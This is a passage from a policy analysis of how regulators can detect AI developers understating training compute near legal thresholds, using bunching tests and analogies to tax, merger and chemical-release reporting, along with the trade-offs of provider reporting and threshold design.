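| 9–10 | 31 | 16 | +15 |
| 10–11 | 4 | 14 | −10 |
| 11–12 | 5 | 13 | −8 |
| 12–13 | 11 | 12 | −1 |
| 13–14 | 12 | 11 | +1 |

There are 19 more models than predicted between 8 and 10 × 10^24 FLOP, and 19 fewer between 10 and 13 × 10^24. The regulator makes the prediction by fitting a smooth curve to the ranges that the threshold shouldn't affect (here, below 8 × 10^24 and above 13 × 10^24) and using it to fill the gap.

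In *Under the Radar*, a study of Spanish firms, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) explain how to choose the ends of the gap. The lower end is where the number of reports starts to rise towards the threshold. They then move the upper end outwards until the missing reports above the threshold roughly equal the extra ones below it. This assumes that every missing report moved below the threshold. If some developers cancelled their models instead, there would be more missing reports above the threshold than extra ones below it.

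The 19 extra models are about 1.1 times the 17 or so predicted per band just below the threshold, so the threshold has displaced about as many models as would normally lie within 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP above it.

The test needs reports from both sides of the threshold, so the European Commission would have to request compute figures from developers that don't have to notify it. It would need to ask everyone in the relevant range, because asking only the developers it suspects would distort the count.

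Imprecise compute estimates also spread out the bunching. A developer that wants to stay under the threshold despite a possible 30% error would stop at about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the extra reports might not appear in the last band. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that Spanish firms didn't bunch in a single spike either, perhaps because some sales are too large to report in part. This spreading makes the estimate of bunching too low, because the fitted curve treats some of the bunching as normal.

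Reports can also cluster for innocent reasons, for example because customers rent chips in round numbers. A regulator can check for this by running the same test at figures that aren't legal thresholds, or on models the law doesn't cover.

Checking the direction of corrections is a simpler test and needs fewer reports. Suppose 20 customers near the threshold correct their totals, 17 of them downwards. If both directions were equally likely, 17 or more of the 20 corrections would be downwards about once in 800 times. Honest corrections may also tend downwards, because careful forecasters leave a margin, so the regulator should compare these corrections with those of customers far from the threshold.

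### Lower use or false reports

Reports bunched just below the threshold don't by themselves show that anyone lied, because a developer that kept its model small can report the same figure as one that understated the size of a larger model.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez faced the same problem in Spain, where a special tax unit has monitored firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue since 1995. Firms on either side of that threshold pay the same taxes and file the same forms, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified. In data on 285,570 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million, reported revenue near the threshold was lower by about €94,000 (1.6%) on average. The firms that bunched just below it lowered theirs by €276,000 to €520,000.

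To find out whether these firms had really sold less, the researchers looked at their costs. Materials fell from almost 80% of revenue below the €6 million threshold to 78% above it, while wages rose from 10% to 11%. Firms that could have grown past the threshold but chose not to should be unusually productive, so they should spend a smaller share of revenue on both materials and wages than firms just above it. The figures instead fit firms that hid some revenue, exaggerated their purchases and paid some wages off the books. The researchers use these patterns to rule out explanations, not as proof of cause.

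The equivalent for AI models is the utilisation that a report implies. Suppose a developer uses 8.0 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which comes to about 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP, and reports 9.5 × 10^24. Its bills and report imply 33% utilisation. A single figure like this means little, since honest developers range from 20% to 60%. But if average implied utilisation dips just below the threshold and recovers just above it, some developers are probably underreporting. Some may only have chosen the most favourable of several acceptable methods, so the regulator should ask how each developer measured its compute.

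| Evidence | If developers cut back | If developers understate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports just below the threshold | High | High |
| Utilisation implied by bills and reports | Normal | Low |
| Telemetry | Matches the reports | Shows more work than the reports |
| When the threshold rises | Reported compute and chip-hours both rise | Reported compute rises more than chip-hours |

A change in the threshold is useful for detecting misreporting because it removes the reason to misreport at a known date. Developers that had limited their computing to stay under the threshold will then need more chips, whereas those that had lied only need to report the true number. This comparison can mislead when a developer splits its computing between providers and leaves one provider's chips out of its report. Its utilisation will look normal at each provider, so the regulator needs bills from all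 of them.

Little bunching doesn't necessarily mean that reports are honest. In Spain, firms that sold mainly to other businesses bunched about twice as much as shops, restaurants and hotels. Sales to businesses leave records that the tax unit can check, so those firms had more reason to avoid it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez note that restaurants might evade more tax and not worry about extra auditors. If a regulator rarely checks models above 10^25 FLOP, developers have less reason to stay below that threshold, and their reports will show little bunching there.

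Firms may also try harder to avoid closer scrutiny than to save money. Spanish firms below another revenue limit paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, but the researchers found no bunching just below it.

### Mergers and toxic chemicals

American merger law shows more clearly what happens when a threshold moves. Firms must notify the competition authorities before a merger above a certain size, although the authorities may also challenge smaller ones. The notification threshold rose from $10 million to $50 million in 2001, according to *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (American Economic Association, 2019).

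After the threshold for reporting mergers was raised, notifications fell by 70%. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Mergers still above the threshold showed no such rise, so the change in the law probably caused it. The prospect of a review had been deterring some mergers. Raising a compute threshold might similarly encourage developers to attempt projects that they would have avoided under scrutiny.

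Firms also became more secretive. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), found that by 2011 the number of mergers with undisclosed prices had grown nearly 50% relative to those with published prices. He estimated some of the hidden prices from company accounts. If a company reports spending $40 million on acquisitions in a year and made only one, that merger cost $40 million. Counting the hidden mergers raised his estimate of the output affected from $273 billion to $658 billion. A regulator could similarly compare the computing a developer reported with the spending on computing in its accounts.

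The merger threshold has changed every year since 2005. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart describe deals bunching just below the threshold, with the bunching shifting after each annual change. They found no bunching around the following year's threshold, or in hotels and real estate, which are always exempt. Their journal article, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, reports 28% to 45% more deals just below the threshold than expected. These deals more often included payments that depended on later results, which gave the parties more room to choose a value. AI developers have similar room when they estimate utilisation.

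Reporting thresholds can also make trends look better than they are. American factories must publish their releases of listed toxic chemicals, but only if they use more than a set amount. Suppose the threshold is 25,000 pounds, and a factory processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical one year and 24,000 the next. If its actual releases fall from 5,000 pounds to 4,600, its reported releases fall from 5,000 pounds to zero.

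*What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimates the size of this effect using figures from Massachusetts, which collects data on chemical use as well as releases. Up to 40% of the reported fall in releases may have come from factories that no longer had to report. Rankings that sorted factories into four groups by their releases could be wrong up to 45% of the time. A fall in the number of notified AI models could likewise mean that developers had moved just below the threshold. Massachusetts also asks factories that stop reporting a chemical to explain why, and a provider could ask the same of customers that stop returning compute forms.

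### AI models near the thresholds

No one appears to have published a bunching test for AI models near 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Many public compute figures are outsiders' estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of two and so can't reveal small adjustments by developers.

Even with perfect data, there may be too few models to tell misreporting from chance. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast a median of 106 or 114 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, with 21 or 34 of them above 10^26, depending on how developers divide compute between large and small models. That leaves 80 to 85 models between the two thresholds. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only three or four would fall between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that band would be empty by chance about one time in thirty.

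The invented table has about four times as many models as the forecast. With a quarter as many, the regulator would see 13 models between 8 and 10 × 10^24 FLOP where it expected 8.5, and chance would produce at least 13 about one time in eleven. The regulator would therefore need several years of reports to be confident that the excess was not due to chance. In the meantime, it could examine every model between about 7.7 and 13 × 10^24 FLOP, the range in which a 30% error could change the legal result. That is only about 20 models at the forecast density.

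### Too many reports

Customers tend to underreport because a notification brings duties. A provider that reports a customer takes on none of those duties, so it may overreport if it faces legal penalties for missing a violation.

Over-reporting is already a problem in banking. American financial firms filed more than four million reports of suspicious activity in 2023. In Előd Takáts's model, published in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), banks that face heavy fines for failing to report money laundering also report transactions they barely suspect, and the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter. Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

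Suppose a report costs a provider c to prepare, and it pays a fine, F, if it fails to report a real violator. It does best to report whenever the chance that the customer is a violator is greater than

c / F

With c at $5,000 and F at $1 million, c/F is 0.5%. In the earlier example, a classifier contradicted the reports of 32 customers, of whom 2 had actually misreported, so each flag had a 6% chance of being right. Because 6% is above 0.5%, the provider would send all 32 to the regulator without asking the customers anything.

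| Fine for a missed violator | Fee per report | Suspicion at which reporting pays | Would the provider send all 32 flags? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | None | 0.5% | Yes |
| $100,000 | None | 5% | Yes |
| $50,000 | None | 10% | No |
| $1 million | $60,000 | 6.5% | No |

In the last two rows, the provider would do better to question the customers first and report only those whose answers were unconvincing. A lower fine also gives the provider less reason to look for violators. A fee might discourage small providers from reporting at all, though the regulator could refund it when a report proves correct.

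The American remote-access rule could produce defensive licence applications in the same way. A data centre that can't establish who controls a customer may apply for a licence to be safe, and BIS then has to review an application the law may not have required.

### The case against providers as collectors

Cloud providers hold much of the evidence, but making them collect customers' reports gives them a closer view of private work. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, providers would have had to report the expected compute, start and finish dates, and model details for foreign customers' large training runs, along with the customers' security practices, including past breaches (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). A provider that builds its own models could learn a lot about a rival from this information.

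Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the duties would fall only on the few providers that can support large-scale AI and the few customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. But customers of that size are also the most likely to compete with the big providers.

Fixed costs raise a different competition problem because they weigh more heavily on small providers. A compliance team costing $300,000 a year would take 0.3% of revenue at a provider earning $100 million and 6% at one earning $5 million. The smaller provider could be exempt, since $5 million a year pays for only about 285 H100s running constantly at $2 an hour. But at 40% utilisation, those chips do about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, more than a third of the EU threshold, so a customer could cross it in a year by using three such providers.

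Reporting through providers also treats developers unequally. If two developers train identical models, one on rented chips and the other on its own, only the first has an outside company checking its figures. Heim and colleagues would close this gap by treating a company's internal supply of computing as cloud provision, but a company's check on itself is much weaker evidence than an outside check.

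Foreign customers have their own objections. Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts advised President Macron that the American plans endangered privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". They also note that an earlier attempt to write such rules stalled amid industry resistance. Customers who share these concerns may move to providers that require less disclosure.

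The American remote-access rule is still open for comment, and much of the detailed criticism so far comes from law firms that advise suppliers and data centres. National Law Review criticises a 132-page document that makes chip sellers responsible for knowing their customers' customers. BIS's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the government was divided over it. Companies that expect the rule to change may delay spending on compliance.

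The usual answer to providers' fear of losing customers is to apply the same rules to every provider, but a national law normally covers only the providers in one country. The American rule reaches further because it applies to the chips wherever they are. Jones Day notes that it has no exemption for foreign-made equipment containing only a small share of American technology, so a customer can't avoid the rule by choosing a foreign provider that uses such equipment. Other countries have less power to do this because they don't control the supply of chips.

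Allison and Triolo suggest a way to keep sensitive data away from providers. Developers would report training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another, and cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had notified its government. A provider could do this by sending the regulator the monthly list, described earlier, of large customers and their chip-hours, which the regulator would compare with its notifications.

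This meets the privacy objection better than a promise of confidentiality does, because the provider never receives the customer's plans. But the provider also can't compare the customer's report with its own telemetry. A regulator that adopts the scheme would need the power to request that telemetry when a customer's chip-hours are inconsistent with its notification. The scheme also depends on governments cooperating, and Allison and Triolo expect China to be the hardest to include.

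### Changing the threshold

If a threshold causes most of the problems, legislators can try to move or soften it. Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews and say that compute thresholds work best when they cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU's threshold now covers far more than that, if the forecast of more than 100 models is right. To cover only 20 models, it would have to be at least 10^26 FLOP.

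A threshold that rises on a fixed date gives developers a reason to postpone large training runs until then, and the merger evidence suggests that they would soon cluster below the new threshold. Legislators could instead cover the top 15 models by compute, whatever their size. Developers would then have no fixed number to stay under, but they also couldn't know their duties in advance, because their rank would depend on rivals' unpublished totals. They would still gain by understating their compute to rank below the top 15. Bennear's results suggest that such a ranking could be quite unreliable if smaller developers didn't have to report.

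Splitting a threshold into several smaller steps reduces the jump in compliance cost at each one. Suppose the earlier $2 million cost of compliance were divided into four duties of $500,000, starting at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At a 20% chance of detection, deterring a lie across one step would take a penalty of $2 million, compared with $8 million before. A developer at 2.6 × 10^25 could still save the full $2 million by claiming to be below the first step, but it would have to hide more than 60% of its compute, which would probably show up in its bills. The drawbacks are bunching below four thresholds and more disputes about which side of each a model is on.

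Tiers can also depend on the type of model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that, with enough extra compute for each answer, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27. The paper suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them use this extra compute well. Developers would then have a reason to claim that their models lacked such training. Most leading models now receive it, so the lower threshold would probably become the one that mattered.

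A regulator could remove the jump in expected cost by assigning duties at random below the threshold. Suppose the chance of having to comply rose steadily from zero at 5 × 10^24 FLOP to 100% at 10^25 FLOP. Each additional 10^24 FLOP would then raise the customer's expected cost by $400,000. In the earlier example, that much compute is worth $700,000 to the customer (about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation), so it would no longer gain by cutting back. The penalty needed to deter it from hiding 10^24 FLOP would fall to $1.6 million.

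The burden would shift to developers that now have no duties. A developer using 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP would face a 50% chance of a $2 million bill, while a competitor with an identical model might pay nothing, and courts might well object. A developer with an unlucky draw could also restart its project under another name to get a new draw. To prevent this, the regulator would have to tie the draw to the developer and make it after the developer has committed its chips.

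Random inspections, or spot-checks, are a milder option. Heim and colleagues note that neither the EU's law nor the 2023 American executive order set up robust spot-checks. A spot-check takes a few days of an honest developer's staff time instead of costing it $2 million. It doesn't remove the jump in cost at the threshold, so some developers would still keep their models small, but those that lie would be more likely to be caught.
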